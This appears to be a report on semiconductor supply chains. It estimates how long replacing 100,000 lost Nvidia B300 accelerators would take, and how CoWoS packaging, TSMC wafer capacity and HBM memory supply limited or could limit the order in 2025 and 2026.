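| Entering the CoWoS line | 8 |
| Halfway through packaging and testing | 4 |

Under Little's Law, the number of chips at each stage of production equals the output rate multiplied by the time each chip spends there. Semiconductor Engineering gives the example of a factory that processes 4,000 lots a month and takes three months over each, so it has 12,000 lots in process. Nvidia finished about 11,200 accelerators a day in the third quarter of 2025. If each spent eight weeks in packaging and testing, about 630,000 were at that stage at once. Nvidia could have replaced 100,000 lost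 accelerators without any new wafers by reassigning about one in six of those, and the last would have been finished within eight weeks.

Accelerators at this stage also have their memory attached, or soon will, so the owner avoids the longest chain of production steps. The customers who lose their places in the queue have to wait instead.

Epoch AI assumes that about 70 percent of Nvidia's work in process has reached packaging, with a range of 55 to 82 percent. It bases this on the time chips spend at each stage. Its earlier note assumed an even split. Both figures exclude wafers that TSMC is still making, because Nvidia's accounts include a die only once TSMC has delivered it.

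A buyer can take over unfinished chips only while the line for that model is running. In April 2025 the US government banned sales of the H20, a less powerful accelerator Nvidia designed for China. Nvidia canceled its H20 production capacity, and TSMC gave the lines to other products. That July, after the government promised to allow sales again, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said making new H20s from scratch could take nine months, according to The Standard's *Nvidia's China restart faces production obstacles, The Information reports*.

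Nine months is about 39 weeks, roughly five weeks longer than the 34 weeks it takes to make both a chip and its memory from scratch. The extra time may well have been spent in the queue. TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s H20 Production Faces Challenges* (2025) quotes industry insiders who said the relevant TSMC lines were fully booked, with little room for urgent orders.

TrendForce relayed a Chinese media report of a shorter restart time for another model, the H200, saying Nvidia could reassign or expand production capacity within about three months. But fabrication alone takes about that long, so the three months probably covers only getting the capacity back, and the first new chips would arrive later. The report also predicted that Nvidia would serve customers from existing stock in the meantime.

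### Racks and installation

Finished accelerators still have to go into racks. Suppliers can make the cabinets, pumps, cables and switches during the months TSMC spends on the wafers, so only the final batch of accelerators adds its full installation time to the total. The schedule allows about four to eight weeks for this.

Installation ends with burn-in, when technicians run the new machines at full load, often for days, so that weak parts fail before the owner depends on them. This matters most for training, where one bad cable or accelerator can stop a job running on thousands of others.

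Colossus 1, which xAI (now SpaceX's AI business) built in Memphis in 2024, shows that a determined owner can get from the first delivery to useful work in under three weeks. In October of that year, Nvidia announced that training had begun 19 days after the first rack arrived, and that the building and the computer together had taken 122 days. The 19 days may not be the full installation time, although they are often quoted as such, because xAI may still have been adding racks after training began.

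The site's expansion is a better guide to the full job. xAI says it doubled Colossus to 200,000 GPUs in another 92 days, adding an average of almost 1,100 a day. A buyer with a tenth of Nvidia's output in late 2025 would have received accelerators at nearly the same rate, so an installer as fast as xAI could just about have kept up.

xAI's installation pace could not have kept up with the faster delivery of reassigned chips. If Nvidia sent the owner one in six of its accelerators, about 1,800 would arrive each day. The last would leave the factory after eight weeks, but at xAI's pace the installers would need about 13 weeks to set them all up. The owner could hire more people and work at several sites at once. Deliveries or electricity may also have limited xAI's pace more than labor did, so faster installation is possible.

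Current racks are also harder to build than those in Colossus 1, which held ordinary eight-GPU servers. In a GB300 rack, a leak or a bad connection can affect all 72 accelerators. The Financial Times reported in May 2025 that overheating, leaks and faulty connections had delayed the first racks of this type, the GB200 NVL72, before suppliers solved the problems. Separately, Huang said a "hiccup" with the first Blackwell generation had probably delayed Nvidia by a couple of months, as quoted in Wccftech's *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang Confirms Blackwell Ultra*.

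Server manufacturers have been building GB300 racks for over a year, so a repeat order is unlikely to run into delays like these. Vera Rubin racks are much newer, so an owner who chooses them for their greater computing power takes a bigger risk of losing weeks or months to faults that nobody has found yet.

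## Advanced packaging and leading-edge wafers as limits on output

Even when every step runs on schedule, the scarcest input, called the binding limit, caps how many accelerators suppliers can finish. Suppose that in one month TSMC can make logic dies for 900,000 accelerators, memory manufacturers can supply stacks for 800,000, and the packaging lines can handle 600,000. Packaging is then the binding limit, and extra logic dies would pile up unpackaged. Extra packaging capacity would raise output until output reached 800,000, when memory would become the limit.

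An owner replacing a lost cluster can get a scarce component in two ways. It can take over existing capacity, which raises its share of output (s in the formula for replacement time). This can happen quickly, but it leaves another customer with fewer chips. Alternatively, suppliers can add capacity, which raises total output (R) without taking chips from other customers, but the new machines take months or years to arrive. If a component isn't limiting output, the owner may be able to use idle capacity without displacing anyone.

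In 2025, CoWoS packaging was much scarcer than advanced wafers. In 2026 some of those wafers became scarce too.

### Why CoWoS capacity is scarce

CoWoS lines work on wafers 300 millimeters across, as logic factories do, but far fewer packages than dies fit on each wafer because the interposer has to be large enough for everything that sits on it. A reticle-sized die measures up to 26 by 33 millimeters, and Epoch AI allows 11 by 11 millimeters for each memory stack. Two such dies with four stacks on each side therefore need an interposer of at least 52 by 55 millimeters. Only about 16 interposers of that size fit on a wafer, excluding the 3-millimeter rim that TSMC can't use. The same calculation gives about 28 for the older H200, which has one large die and six stacks.

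The move from the H200 to the B300 cut the number of accelerators per packaging wafer by more than 40 percent. Computing power per wafer still rose by about 45 percent, because a B300 has about 2.5 times the 8-bit performance of an H200.

Packages are still getting larger. 张's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese-language account of TSMC's October 2026 earnings call, reports that TSMC now mass-produces packages five times the size of the reticle and is developing versions nine and 14 times its size. Large rectangular packages fit poorly on round wafers, and making the B300 already wastes about a third of each wafer. TSMC is therefore developing CoPoS, a process that uses rectangular panels. TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) puts pilot production in mid-2027 and full mass production in 2028 or 2029, too late to help replace a cluster lost today.

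A packaging line set up for one form of CoWoS can't immediately produce another. In CoWoS-S, the interposer is a single sheet of silicon. This works well for smaller packages, but a larger sheet is harder to make and more likely to warp or crack. CoWoS-L, which the B300 needs, avoids this by using small silicon bridges set in resin. Epoch AI prices a CoWoS-L wafer at about $17,000, against $12,000 for CoWoS-S. It also notes industry reports that unused CoWoS-S stock built up in mid-2025 while CoWoS-L remained in short supply, so spare packaging capacity at TSMC would not necessarily have helped a buyer of B300s.

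Packaging yield is much less of a problem than it was when Blackwell was new. *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026) reported the improvement in May. If the 98 percent figure applies to CoWoS-L, the improvement affects memory more than packaging. To get 100,000 good packages, TSMC would have to start about 105,300 at a yield of 95 percent, or about 102,000 at 98 percent. The higher yield would save only about 200 packaging wafers, but nearly 26,000 stacks of HBM that would otherwise end up in failed packages.

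### The wafers that 100,000 B300s need

With 16 packages per wafer and a cautious yield of 95 percent, making 100,000 B300s would take about 6,600 CoWoS wafers. If TSMC could fit only 14 packages on a wafer, it would take about 7,500.

The earlier estimate of 5,000 wafers for the logic dies assumed 60 dies per wafer and a die yield of 70 percent. Sixty is about right for reticle-sized dies. Die yield is less certain, and Epoch AI's range of 50 to 85 percent gives 4,100 to 7,000 wafers.

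TSMC doesn't publish its CoWoS capacity, and outside estimates for the end of 2026 differ. Epoch AI's study uses 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month. In June, TrendForce relayed a report in Taiwan's *Economic Daily News* that gave 120,000 to 140,000, and in September, AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) gave 130,000.

Epoch AI's figure is probably just older. Epoch's results stop at the end of 2025, so it had little reason to update a forecast for a year later. Meanwhile, TSMC raised its planned 2026 investment from $52–56 billion in January to $60–64 billion in July.

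Nvidia's orders also fit the higher capacity figure better. *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC's Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead* cites a DIGITIMES report that Nvidia had booked 800,000 to 850,000 CoWoS wafers for 2026. If TSMC's capacity rose steadily over the year from 70,000 wafers a month to 130,000, it could package about 1.2 million, and Nvidia would have about 69 percent of them. If capacity rose only to 100,000, Nvidia would have about 81 percent, which seems too high for a company that used 58.5 percent in 2025. This comparison is rough because other companies may be packaging some of Nvidia's wafers.

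Estimates close to 200,000 wafers a month for 2026 include 50,000 to 60,000 from outside packaging companies in addition to TSMC's own capacity.

| Capacity | Wafers for 100,000 B300s | TSMC's wafers per month | Days of TSMC's capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS, end of 2025 | 6,600 | 65,000 to 75,000 | about 3 |
| CoWoS, end of 2026 | 6,600 | 120,000 to 140,000 | about 1.5 |
| Logic, 5-nanometer family, late 2025 | 5,000 | 192,000 | less than 1 |

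An order for one million B300s would take up all of TSMC's late-2026 packaging capacity for about half a month, ten times as long as an order for 100,000.

The replacement order is therefore small compared with TSMC's capacity, but other customers have already booked nearly all of that capacity. If TSMC gave the owner 5 percent of its CoWoS capacity at the end of 2026, the whole order would enter packaging within about a month.

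### What limited output in 2025

Epoch AI estimated how much of the world's packaging, memory and advanced wafers went into accelerators from Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon in each quarter of 2024 and 2025. It started with its estimates of chip sales and assigned two-thirds of the packaging for each quarter's sales to the quarter before, because packaging and testing take eight weeks. It then added chips that had used up parts but had not been sold, including about 700,000 H200s that Nvidia reportedly had in stock at the end of 2025, and converted the number of chips into wafers with calculations like those above.

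To estimate the world's supply of logic wafers, Epoch AI divided TSMC's revenue from each process by an estimated price per wafer, then added about a tenth for other manufacturers. For CoWoS, it interpolated linearly between analysts' estimates of year-end capacity. Most of these inputs are uncertain, so it ran the calculation 10,000 times, drawing each uncertain input from a range of values.

The four designers used 98 percent of CoWoS capacity in the fourth quarter of 2024 and 99 percent in the first quarter of 2025. TSMC then expanded that capacity quickly, and the designers' share fell to between 83 and 86 percent for the rest of the year. Over all of 2025, they used about 87 percent of CoWoS capacity but only about 10 percent of the wafers in TSMC's 3- and 5-nanometer families and their equivalents elsewhere.

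Epoch AI also published an estimate of over 90 percent for CoWoS and about 12 percent for logic. The logic figures differ mostly because this estimate assumed a longer delay between wafer production and sale. It therefore compared the accelerators of 2025 with wafers from September 2024 to August 2025, when TSMC was making fewer wafers.

JPMorgan and Epoch AI have similar estimates of CoWoS use for some companies. For Nvidia in 2024, JPMorgan estimated 192,000 wafers and Epoch AI estimated 187,000. Their estimates for Google's 2025 TPUs differ more, at 96,000 and 81,000 wafers respectively, perhaps because JPMorgan includes other chips that Broadcom helps to make.

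According to Epoch AI, the remaining 16 percent of CoWoS capacity in late 2025 includes use by designers outside the study, stocks held by suppliers and errors in the estimates, as well as unused lines. At about 66,000 wafers a month, 16 percent is roughly 10,600. If all of that had been idle and suitable for CoWoS-L, it could have packaged 100,000 B300s in under three weeks of line time without taking capacity from anyone. The amount that was idle and suitable was probably much smaller.

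TSMC's logic wafer capacity can be fully booked even if accelerators use only a tenth of it, because phones and computers use the rest. But with a share that small, moving a few percent of the other wafers to accelerators would substantially increase the supply for them. TSMC's packaging lines had no comparable group of other customers whose capacity could be reassigned. This is good evidence that packaging limited accelerator output more than logic wafers did in 2025. HBM was also very scarce by the end of that year.

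### The 3-nanometer shortage of 2026

Accelerator designers then moved to TSMC's 3-nanometer family, N3, which phone makers already used heavily. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) reports that Nvidia's Rubin, Google's newer TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3 all use N3, as do the central processors and some of the network chips in Rubin racks. Chiam and colleagues estimated in March that AI would take just under 60 percent of N3 output in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027.

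These shares are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's 10 percent for 2025, because Epoch AI counted only accelerators and included the larger 5-nanometer family. Still, the change is large, and it leaves TSMC with fewer phone and computer wafers to reassign. Chiam and colleagues expected TSMC to run its N3 lines at more than 100 percent of nominal capacity in the second half of 2026, partly by sending some steps to other factories.

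Weak phone sales could free some wafers. Chiam and colleagues calculated that a quarter of the year's 437,000 phone wafers would be enough to make about 700,000 Rubin GPUs. At that rate, 100,000 Rubins need roughly 16,000 wafers, three times as many as 100,000 B300s need. But an owner would need fewer than 100,000 Rubins to match its lost computing power, and even 16,000 wafers is less than 4 percent of the phone total.

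A repeat order for B300s avoids the worst of this shortage, at least for now, because their dies are made with a 5-nanometer-family process. But TSMC is converting some of its 5-nanometer machines to make 3-nanometer wafers, according to the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), so the order isn't fully protected.

That conversion doesn't seem to have reduced 5-nanometer output by mid-2026. The 5-nanometer family brought in 33 percent of TSMC's wafer revenue in the second quarter, when total revenue was $40.2 billion. Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, a record of the January earnings call, puts advanced packaging in the low teens as a percentage of 2026 revenue. If wafers made up about 85 percent of total revenue, 5-nanometer wafers earned around $11.3 billion in the second quarter, against $10.1 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Higher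 prices may explain some or all of the increase, but a steep fall in output is unlikely.

Sources disagree about whether wafers or packaging now limit output more. Chiam and colleagues argued in March that wafers had become the main bottleneck and that the CoWoS shortage was easing. But in July TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors that packaging capacity was so tight that "now it limits my customers' growth." TrendForce reported in June that demand for CoWoS exceeded supply by around 20 percent, and that investors expected the gap to narrow to about 10 percent by the end of the year. In September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) found both wafers and packaging in short supply.

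Packaging and leading-edge wafers can both limit output. Chiam and colleagues point out that TSMC has no reason to build packaging lines for dies it cannot make, so it expands the two together, and either can fall slightly behind. Which one limits output also depends on the accelerator. Packaging is more likely than wafers to delay an order for B300s, because they need CoWoS-L but not N3 wafers. For Rubin, either could be the limit.

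Smaller shortages could also delay an order. TSMC reported in July that it was short of testers because some new products need much more testing. It also said that power management chips for AI data centers were scarce. TSMC makes these chips on old processes, so more 3-nanometer capacity would not ease that shortage.

### How long it takes to add capacity

Suppliers could respond to a large loss by building more capacity, but most of it would arrive too late for the replacement order.

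| Addition | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Packaging machines for an existing building | 7 to 9 months for delivery, then installation and testing |
| Machines for a finished wafer factory | About 9 to 11 months |
| A new wafer factory | 15 to 20 months from announcement |
| A new generation of chip process, with its factories | 5 to 7 years |

The delivery time for packaging machines comes from Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*. In late October, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* gave a figure of eight months, so waits had not shortened. If TSMC ordered machines on the day of the loss, needed only a month to install them, and then took eight weeks for packaging and testing, the first accelerators from the new line would be ready after about 11 months. With an existing line, a B300 takes about five and a half months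 from a blank wafer, if the memory is on hand.

The times for wafer factories come from two TSMC projects that 张 describes. TSMC has finished the building for its second Arizona factory, was installing machines there in October 2026, and plans to start production in the third quarter of 2027. It also announced an extra 3-nanometer factory in Tainan, Taiwan, where it plans to start volume production in the first half of 2028. After either factory opens, its first wafers will need about three months of fabrication and then packaging.

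Money alone can't do much to shorten the wait. According to Chiam and colleagues, TSMC lacks cleanroom space, the dust-free halls where chip machines stand, and won't be able to meet demand fully for about two years. Wccftech's *TSMC Is Pouring $56 Billion Into New Fabs* reports that TSMC did not normally add capacity for a process that had passed its peak, but is now building three more 3-nanometer factories, in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan, to catch up.

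The capacity that TSMC ordered before the loss is much more useful to the owner. If CoWoS capacity grew from about 70,000 to 130,000 wafers a month during 2026, it grew by an average of 5,000 each month. The capacity added in one month could package 100,000 B300s in about six weeks. Chen reported expectations of at least 200,000 wafers a month in 2027, which would mean slightly faster growth. Customers have presumably booked most of these new lines already, so the owner would still be taking someone else's place. But TSMC may find it easier to delay a customer's expansion than to cut that customer's current deliveries.

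### Packaging outside TSMC

Outside packaging companies could help within a year, mainly because they already do this work for Nvidia. The largest are Amkor and Taiwan's ASE, which owns SPIL. If these companies add the 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month that TrendForce describes, an order for 100,000 B300s would take up about four days of that new capacity. Chiam and colleagues report that Nvidia recently went to Amkor to package H200s when it looked as though the US government would license their sale to China.

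A B300 is harder to package than an H200 because it needs CoWoS-L. Outside packagers are also busy. In October 2026, the Taiwanese news outlet 三立新聞網 reported in *台積電CoWoS將漲價2成* that the leading packagers were running out of capacity and that orders were spilling over to smaller firms. Those firms mostly package simpler chips, so they probably couldn't assemble B300s, but they could help indirectly by taking ordinary work off the larger companies.

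Intel offers a different process, EMIB, which places small silicon bridges in the substrate so the package doesn't need a large interposer. Google and Amazon are adopting EMIB for some accelerators, according to Chiam and colleagues, and Wei welcomed it as a way to relieve TSMC's own lines. SemiAnalysis reported that Intel was aiming to certify one fine-pitch version for packages of 4.5 times the reticle size by the end of 2026. The B300's interposer is about 3.3 times the reticle size, so size alone wouldn't rule out EMIB.

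But Nvidia designed the B300 for CoWoS-L. To use EMIB, it would have to redesign the package and substrate and test the result for reliability, which would probably take most of a year even if Intel had free capacity. Yield could also be lower. *Intel's EMIB Hits 90% Yield as Analyst Signals Foundry Breakthrough* (Mujtaba) reports one analyst's estimate of 90 percent. At that rate, 100,000 good packages would use about 9,000 more sets of dies and memory than at TSMC's reported 98 percent. EMIB is more useful to an owner whose accelerators already use it. It could also help a B300 buyer indirectly if other designers moved to Intel and freed capacity at TSMC.

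American plants will not add much packaging within a year. Zuhair reports that TSMC plans two advanced packaging plants in Arizona, with mass production expected by 2028. Until then, Arizona wafers that need TSMC's own CoWoS lines have to go to Taiwan. According to AsiaAI.FYI, it is unclear how much of Arizona's output companies will be able to package in the United States even as more capacity opens. Sending wafers to Taiwan matters little for an ordinary replacement order, since air freight adds only days to a process that takes months, but it would matter far more if ships and planes could not reach the island.

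## High-bandwidth memory as a limit on output

TSMC can package an accelerator only if it has the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that goes inside. HBM became scarcer during 2025 while packaging capacity grew, and by late 2026 memory manufacturers had promised most of their 2027 output. 100,000 B300s would use only three or four days of the world's HBM production, but almost all of that production already has a buyer.

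### How manufacturers build a stack

Memory companies make HBM stacks from DRAM wafers, which they build layer by layer, much as TSMC makes logic wafers. HBM dies need room for thousands of vertical connections, so they are larger than ordinary memory dies of the same capacity and fewer fit on a wafer.

The connections, called through-silicon vias, are copper-filled holes a few thousandths of a millimeter wide. A badly filled hole can ruin a die even if all the die's memory cells work. To expose the copper, the manufacturer fixes the wafer to a rigid carrier and grinds it from about three-quarters of a millimeter thick to a few hundredths. A wafer that thin warps and cracks easily.

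The manufacturer stacks only memory dies that have passed a test. The base die beneath them comes from a separate wafer, so a shortage of base dies can delay stacking even when the memory dies are finished.

Losses grow quickly with the number of layers. If each of twelve layers bonds correctly 99 percent of the time, 89 percent of stacks work, and at 98 percent per layer, 78 percent do. Finally, technicians run each stack hot and at full speed, and reject any that are too slow for the accelerator.

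These extra steps are the main reason HBM takes one and a half to two months longer to make than ordinary server memory. HBM also requires many wafers. About 500 dies of 11 by 11 millimeters fit on a wafer, so the 9.6 million memory dies in 100,000 B300s would take about 19,000 wafers if every die worked. If a fifth of the dies were lost in production, the order would need 24,000 memory wafers, about twice as many as for its logic and packaging combined.

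Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) put the "trade ratio" between HBM and DDR5 server memory at three to one, meaning that the wafer area used to make one gigabyte of HBM could produce three gigabytes of DDR5. Micron expects the ratio to rise with each generation. By May 2026 it was already above three, according to Otto (2026), in *Micron*.

At a three-to-one ratio, the memory for 100,000 B300s displaces about 86 million gigabytes of ordinary memory, enough for more than five million laptops with 16 gigabytes each. Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix* (2025) reported that HBM made up about 20 percent of the company's DRAM shipments. If that means 20 percent of the gigabytes, the same ratio implies that HBM was using around 43 percent of SK Hynix's DRAM wafers.

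Memory companies could therefore make more HBM by making less ordinary memory, but they have less reason to do so than they once had. SK Hynix's finance chief said in October 2026 that higher HBM4 prices would narrow the gap in profitability between HBM and ordinary DRAM (박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료…HBM4 가치 반영*). This implies that ordinary DRAM was the more profitable of the two.

### The memory in 100,000 accelerators

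Each B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM3E, so 100,000 of them need 28.8 million gigabytes, or 800,000 stacks of twelve three-gigabyte dies. If 2 percent of packages fail, the total rises to about 29.4 million gigabytes, or 816,000 stacks.

This is harder to express as a fraction of world supply, because Epoch AI measures HBM supply in dollars, using Micron's estimate of a $35 billion market in 2025. Converting that to gigabytes requires a price per gigabyte, which can be estimated from the H200, since it also uses HBM3E. Epoch AI estimates that an H200's parts cost $3,480. Subtracting about $430 each for the logic die and packaging, and $500 for smaller components, leaves roughly $2,100 for 141 gigabytes of memory, or $15 per gigabyte.

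At that price, the memory for 100,000 B300s would have cost about $440 million in 2025. That is 1.3 percent of the year's HBM market, or between four and five days of supply. The market grew to $11.2 billion in the fourth quarter, when the same memory would have been three and a half days of supply.

Prices have risen too much since then for the dollar method to work for late 2026, but output can also be estimated from Nvidia's sales. If Nvidia sells 14,000 to 24,000 accelerators a day, each with 288 gigabytes, and still uses about 69 percent of the world's HBM as it did in 2025, the world produces 6 to 10 million gigabytes a day. The lower half is probably too low, since the dollar method already gives about 8 million for the end of 2025. At 8 to 10 million gigabytes a day, the order needs three to four days of world output.

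Nvidia's next generation of accelerators, Rubin, needs the same amount of memory per chip but uses HBM4. Nexithon Technologies' *Nvidia's Rubin ships 13% less memory bandwidth than the launch deck promised* (2026) gives 288 gigabytes per Rubin, and PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait* gives 20.7 terabytes for a rack of 72, which is about the same per chip. So 100,000 Rubins in racks also need 28.8 million gigabytes. Nvidia cut the total for the smaller eight-accelerator system from 2.3 to 2 terabytes, or about 250 gigabytes per accelerator, so 100,000 accelerators in those systems would need only 25 million gigabytes.

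An owner who replaces B300s with Rubins may need fewer of them, depending on what the cluster does. A Rubin can read 19.2 terabytes a second from its memory, against 8 for a B300, so for work limited by memory speed, fewer than half as many Rubins would be enough, and they would need about 12 million gigabytes of HBM. But if the owner needs room to hold very large models, switching to Rubins doesn't reduce the HBM needed, because both accelerators hold the same amount.

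### How HBM became scarce

In 2024, accelerators designed by Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used between 64 and 68 percent of the world's HBM by value. Much of the rest went to China, where companies were stockpiling it before US export controls took effect in December. The four designers' share of HBM then rose steeply while their share of packaging fell.

| Quarter | Four designers' share of CoWoS | Four designers' share of HBM, by value | World HBM market |
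|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 98 percent | 64 percent | $7.5 billion |
| First quarter of 2025 | 99 percent | 85 percent | $6.5 billion |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 86 percent | 92 percent | $9.5 billion |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 84 percent | 97 percent | $11.2 billion |

Nvidia accounts for most of the change. Its HBM use nearly tripled, from $8.4 billion in 2024 to $24.3 billion in 2025, while the world market doubled. Nvidia's use grew mainly because each new model carried more memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes and a B300 has 288. The export controls also freed some memory that Chinese companies would otherwise have bought.

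The 97 percent figure is less reliable than the trend. Epoch AI had to guess how much memory was in the unfinished and unsold accelerators that Nvidia held at the end of its financial year, and it assigned most of that memory to that one quarter. It also counts memory as used when Nvidia buys it for stock. Epoch AI's figure for all of 2025, about 90 percent, is more reliable. TrendForce estimates Nvidia's share that year at 68 percent, close to Epoch AI's 69 percent.

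Even so, HBM was clearly scarcer than packaging by then. The four designers left over about $340 million worth of HBM in the entire fourth quarter. The memory for 100,000 B300s would have cost more than that, so an owner could not have filled the order from spare memory.

### Contracts for 2027 and beyond

Memory supply remained tight in 2026. In August, *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply* (Han, 2026) cited industry sources who said manufacturers had finished much of their negotiation over 2027 capacity. *报道：存储三大原厂“2027年产能已提前售罄”，应验“明年是存储最短缺年份* (鲍, 2026), an account of the same reporting, makes the stronger claim that Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron had allocated all their DRAM and HBM for 2027. It adds that buyers typically got 60 to 70 percent of what they wanted.

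In its October earnings call, SK Hynix said its DRAM and HBM were effectively sold out through 2029, including deals still under negotiation (권 and 박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청*). Signed long-term agreements cover a little over half of the company's capacity for 2027 and 2028, according to *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (Nam, 2026). For HBM, though, SK Hynix has already settled 2027 volumes and prices with its main customers.

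By December 2025, Micron had agreed on prices and volumes for all its 2026 HBM. At the end of September 2026, most of its 2027 HBM was under contract, and customers had committed to more than 75 percent of its total 2027 output, as 鲍 reported from the company's earnings call. Many of these customers have signed "take-or-pay" agreements, which oblige them to pay for the memory even if they don't take it, and have pledged $32 billion, mostly in cash deposits.

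The evidence for Samsung is weaker because it comes from the industry sources behind the August reports, not from the company. This matters because Samsung may now be the largest supplier. 권 and 박 cite an estimate by the research firm Bernstein that Samsung overtook SK Hynix in HBM revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

Memory companies benefit when customers believe supply is short, so their forecasts warrant some caution. SK Hynix expects the shortage to last until 2030 (Ganglani, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*, 2026), and Micron expects supply to be tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026 (Evertiq, *Memory boom*, 2026). Customers' deposits and the changes Nvidia is making to its products are better evidence than these forecasts.

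Wang (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise*, reported that Nvidia was moving a future accelerator from stacks of twelve dies to stacks of eight. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra* describes test versions with as little as 192 gigabytes of memory. Shorter stacks allow the same number of memory dies to supply more accelerators. The 9.6 million dies in 100,000 B300s would fill 1.2 million eight-die stacks, enough for 150,000 accelerators with 192 gigabytes each.

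SK Hynix also attributes the move from 12-layer to 8-layer stacks to short supply. Its managers said that customers were requesting more than twice what it could supply and wanted more stacks from a limited amount of memory, according to 권 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "HBM 12단→8단 하향은 공급 부족 때문…고객 주문 2배*. They added that every stack needs its own base die, bonding and testing, so shorter stacks relieve the shortage of memory wafers but add work at the later stages of production.

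Nvidia also lowered the speed it advertises for Rubin's memory from 22 to 19.2 terabytes a second (Amir, 2026, *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*). A lower requirement probably lets more stacks pass their final test. *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026) cites media reports that Nvidia made the cut to ease pressure on its supply chain.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion* reported in August 2026 that Nvidia had committed to buying up to $160 billion of memory, including under its agreement with SK Hynix. That is more than four times the value of the HBM market in 2025. The commitment covers more than one year and may include other kinds of memory, such as the chips beside Nvidia's central processors. Even if HBM now cost three times the 2025 estimate, the memory for 100,000 B300s would cost less than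 1 percent of the $160 billion.

An owner that buys from Nvidia therefore doesn't have to find memory itself. It needs Nvidia to assign it accelerators for which Nvidia has already secured memory. A small chip designer without memory supply contracts would be in a much worse position, even if it had logic dies and a packaging slot ready.

### Why one accelerator's memory can't go into another

Buyers can't easily substitute one HBM stack for another, which makes a shortage harder to manage. The biggest obstacle is that different generations are incompatible. An HBM4 stack has a 2,048-bit connection to the processor, twice as wide as HBM3E's, and a different layout of contacts, so the B300, which uses HBM3E, and Rubin, which uses HBM4, can't use each other's memory.

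This matters for a repeat order of B300s because memory companies are moving to HBM4. Otto reports that Micron began shipping HBM4 for Rubin in March 2026 and was increasing output about twice as fast as it had for twelve-die HBM3E. SK Hynix expected to ship more HBM4 than HBM3E in the fourth quarter, and planned to have its new M15X factory at full capacity by the end of the year to make more HBM4. If HBM3E has fallen to half of world HBM output, the memory for 100,000 B300s equals six to eight days of HBM3E production instead of three to four, and that figure will keep rising as HBM3E is phased out.

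Even within one generation of memory, an accelerator designer has to qualify each supplier's stacks for each chip, because stacks from two companies can meet the same published standard and still behave differently beside a hot processor. Engineers build test packages with the memory and check speed, heat and errors over long runs. If something fails, the supplier may have to change the design and start a new batch of wafers, which adds months.

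The schedule for HBM4E, the generation after HBM4, gives a rough idea of how long qualification takes. SK Hynix finished supplying samples in the second quarter of 2026, and customers were still qualifying them in late October, according to 박 (2026), *SK하이닉스 "커스텀 HBM 중요해져…주요 고객과 프로젝트 진행"*. That is at least four months, though that period includes development as well as testing. Epoch AI lists changing qualification dates for HBM3E among the reasons the HBM market grew unevenly in 2024 and 2025.

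If one of Nvidia's suppliers had spare HBM3E made for another designer, Nvidia could use that memory quickly only if it had already approved the version for the B300. The stacks would also need the right number of dies. Eight-die stacks with the same three-gigabyte dies would give a B300 only 192 gigabytes, as much as the older B200, and Nvidia would have to test and sell the chip as a different product.

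Custom memory will make swapping even harder. SK Hynix is working with major customers on HBM tailored to their accelerators, and Micron plans custom versions of HBM4E. A stack made for one company's chip may have no other use. Manufacturers also can't recover memory from a finished accelerator, because TSMC has bonded it permanently into the package.

### Memory in an emergency order

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* describes memory as the bottleneck of 2025, which was probably right for total output by the end of the year. But memory might not determine how quickly a single urgent order could be filled, because that depends mostly on what share of the supply the owner can get.

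| Order | Share of world HBM output | Days of output needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 accelerators | all | 3 to 4 |
| 100,000 accelerators | 10 percent | 30 to 40 |
| 100,000 accelerators | 5 percent | 60 to 80 |
| One million accelerators | all | 30 to 40 |
| One million accelerators | 10 percent | 300 to 400 |

Memory would take longer than packaging if the owner had the same share of each. With 5 percent of the world's HBM output, the owner would wait two to three months for all its memory to leave the factories, while packaging would take about a month with 5 percent of TSMC's capacity. For B300s, the wait for memory could be four to five months if the owner got 5 percent of HBM3E output alone.

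But Nvidia could give one customer a much larger share for a short time, because it already buys most of the world's HBM and keeps some in stock. It had $3.8 billion of raw materials in January 2026. Epoch AI assumes that 70 to 80 percent of this was for data center accelerators and that HBM made up about half of that portion. At $15 per gigabyte, the HBM would have been enough for around 330,000 B300s, or about 180,000 under Epoch AI's lowest assumptions. Nvidia needed this memory for normal production, since 330,000 accelerators was only about a month's sales, but it could have used some for an emergency order and replaced it from later deliveries.

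Much more memory is still in the factories. If the world makes 8 to 10 million gigabytes a day and each stack takes half a year, about 1.5 to 1.8 billion gigabytes are in production at any time. The order needs about 2 percent of that, or perhaps 4 percent of the HBM3E. The half-year production time wouldn't delay the order, because manufacturers wouldn't have to start new wafers. They would only have to send nearly finished stacks to a different accelerator, and most of them would be going to Nvidia anyway.

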